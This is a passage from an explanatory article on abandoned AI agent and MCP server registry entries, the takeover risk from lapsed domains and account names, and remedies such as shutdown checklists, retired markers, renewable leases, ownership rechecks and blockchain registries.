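Kraishan's count covers only the entries in the official registry that have a usable GitHub link. A server whose repository is missing may still work, since its package may be on npm or it may run at a remote address. The developer may also have made the code private. Kraishan doesn't report how many of the missing repositories were under account names that anyone could register, which is the number needed to estimate the risk of takeover.

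Padilla's 41.6% is the share of servers found in one scan but not in the next, three days later. The total fell by less, 36%, from 464 to 296, because the second scan also found 25 servers that the first had not. Padilla attributes most of the disappearances to short-lived hosting, such as test deployments and developers' laptops going offline. The scanner may also account for part of the change, since it had found only 140 servers three days before it found 464. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of abandonment, but it shows how often addresses fall out of use. Some of the addresses were on shared hosting platforms, where a released name may become available to others, as AgreeTo's did.

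The last study in the table reached 20 of 29 endpoints from the official registry and 56 of 150 from Smithery. The Smithery sample gave popular and little-used servers equal weight, so the total isn't an estimate for all servers. The paper appeared in September 2026 and dates its measurements to June 2025, which is doubtful because the official registry opened three months after that.

None of the five studies measures orphaned registrations directly, because an outsider can see whether a link works but not whether anyone is still responsible for it. Li and Gao come closest by asking who could claim the link's address.

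### Shutting down in the right order

The easiest remedy is a shutdown checklist. An owner should give up an address only after removing every entry that leads to it. For the invoice agent, the firm would first tell its customers and mark the agent as retired in both registries. Then it would stop incoming data, cancel the payment token and delete the DNS records that point to the hosting company before closing the hosting account. It would give up the domain last, preferably after keeping it for some years, since the annual fee is small compared with one misdirected payment.

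To do this, the firm needs a list of its registrations, which is easiest to start when it creates the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also proposes that a company's identity provider announce the removal to every connected organization, so that each can delete the agent from its access lists. The announcement would reach business partners, but not a public registry or a stranger that saved the agent's address.

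Checklists don't help if the owner goes bankrupt, dies or loses interest. For those cases, the registry has to act without the owner.

### Retired markers

When an owner reports that an agent has been retired, a registry can delete the entry or keep it with a permanent "retired" marker. Deletion may let someone else register the name. Other directories also cannot distinguish a deleted entry from one that is missing because of a temporary fault. A marker keeps the name reserved and lets anyone with an old copy of the entry find out that the agent was retired.

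The marker works only if search results reflect it. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) tested this in a registry on Amazon's cloud, where searches returned published agents and left out drafts and deprecated ones, so a client searching there would not find the retired agent. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for an agent registry, adds that mirrors (copies of a registry that others run) should pass on such changes within a fixed time. Otherwise the invoice agent could still appear active in a mirror after being retired in the original registry.

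Neither measure helps a purchasing agent that has saved the address and goes straight to billing.example. Keeping the domain would protect that agent, and so would a stored key.

### Leases

A registry can put an expiry date on each entry so that entries lapse after their owners disappear. A fixed date would also remove agents that are still in use, so the registry could let owners extend it. Each entry would then be a lease, which the owner has to renew to keep the agent in the search results.

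Suppose each lease lasts 30 days and the owner's software makes up to three attempts to renew it before it runs out. Each attempt fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. The lease lapses by mistake only if all three fail:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

In a registry with 20,000 maintained agents, the number of attempts makes a large difference:

| Attempts | Chance of a mistaken lapse | Agents affected per 30 days |
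|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 50 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.5 |

With three attempts, the registry would wrongly drop about 30 agents a year. If leases lasted only a day, each agent would face this risk 365 times a year, and the total would rise to about 900.

Real failures are often not independent. If the renewal program has crashed or its credential has expired, all three attempts will fail. If this happens to one agent in 1,000 each period, the chance of a mistaken lapse is about 0.1125%, or about 22.5 agents per period instead of 2.5. A fourth attempt by the same broken program would hardly help. Spreading the attempts over a week and alerting a person after the first failure would give the owner time to fix the problem.

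If alice stops renewing her 30-day lease when she deletes her GitHub account, her entry disappears from the search results within 30 days, well before anyone can register her name. The lease gives less protection if she renames the account, because she is still active and her software may keep renewing the entry with the old address. Each renewal should therefore confirm the address as well as the owner.

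The registry must also decide what counts as proof of ownership. If control of the domain is enough, the stranger who buys billing.example can renew the firm's lease. The registry should require a signature made with the key that created the entry, or with a successor authorized with that key. An owner who loses the key would then need another way to prove its identity, which an attacker might try to abuse.

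Even a correct renewal shows only that the owner's software is running. A forgotten program could renew the registration of an agent whose creator left the company years ago. Asking a named person to confirm the registration once a year would catch some of these cases, though people may click "confirm" without checking.

The main objection to leases is that they remove legitimate but idle agents. A tool for annual tax returns may receive no requests for ten months, and a volunteer who maintains a small server may miss a renewal while on holiday. The objection is much stronger against Guo and colleagues' one-year activity rule, because an owner can renew a lease without changing code or having customers.

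The registry can also reduce the harm from mistakes. When a lease lapses, the registry could hide the entry from searches, keep the name reserved and let the owner restore the entry with the original key. An agent's regular customers would still have its address. For most tools, removing thousands of abandoned entries is worth a few days out of the search results, but an agent that depends on new customers might want a longer lease.

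### Checking ownership again

A registry can also repeat the ownership check it made at registration, which Microsoft's store never did for AgreeTo's address. The repeated check must confirm that the address still has the same owner, not just that it has one. For a GitHub account, the registry can compare the account number. For a domain, it can look for the original public key and treat a different key as a new publisher until the change is signed with the old key.

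The domain's registration date is another clue. If it is later than the date of the registry entry, the domain probably lapsed and a new owner registered it. This comparison misses domains that were sold, because a sale doesn't reset the registration date.

Unlike leases, these checks require nothing from honest owners, but they detect only a change of control. If alice loses interest and keeps her account, every ownership check will succeed as long as the account exists, while a lease she has to renew herself will run out. A registry with many small publishers would probably benefit from both.

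### Registries that can't delete

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes it as a draft from August 2025, but people already use it widely. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 386,665 registered identities on 26 networks.

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each registration is a token in the owner's digital wallet, with a pointer to a file that lists the agent's endpoints. The owner can change the pointer or transfer the token, but nobody can delete the pointers and hashes already on the blockchain. This preserves a record for auditors, but it also means that a registry operator can't erase abandoned entries.

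Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on three networks up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No pointer to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Only about 12,000 registrations (7%) had a valid file that declared a service, and a declared service may not respond. Most of the others are probably not strictly orphans, because there is little sign that they ever had a working agent. Their owners may still hold the tokens. Owners who add the pointer later usually do so within a day, so entries that have been empty for months will probably stay empty.

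The registry gives each new agent the next number in sequence, so a stranger can't take over an abandoned agent by registering its number again, as they could with a GitHub name. But on Base, 27% of registrations point to a file at an ordinary HTTPS address. If the owner lets that domain lapse, its next owner can rewrite the file and send clients to a new endpoint without touching the token. A file stored on the blockchain can't be changed this way, but the endpoints it lists may still be on a lapsed domain. In either case, the domain's new owner also benefits from any good reviews the agent has.

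Some versions of the standard let owners retire an agent without deleting it. On the Injective network, deregistering an agent changes its status to "Deregistered" and leaves the token and its history in place, according to Injective's *Identity Standard*. Concordium's *CIS-8004* (2026) includes an agent status and a function for revoking the agent. For clients, such a status works as well as deletion if the search services they use act on it. But someone has to set it, and an owner who has lost the wallet key can't sign the change.

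A lease would cover that case. The Ethereum draft lets owners attach extra data to an agent, so an owner could store a renewal date and update it every month. Posting a review on Ethereum cost a median of about five cents in Xiong and colleagues' study, and less than half a cent on the other two networks, so a monthly update of similar size should be affordable. If the owner lost the key, the date would pass and clients could ignore the entry, although it would stay on the blockchain forever. Developers of clients and search services would first have to agree on where to look for the date.
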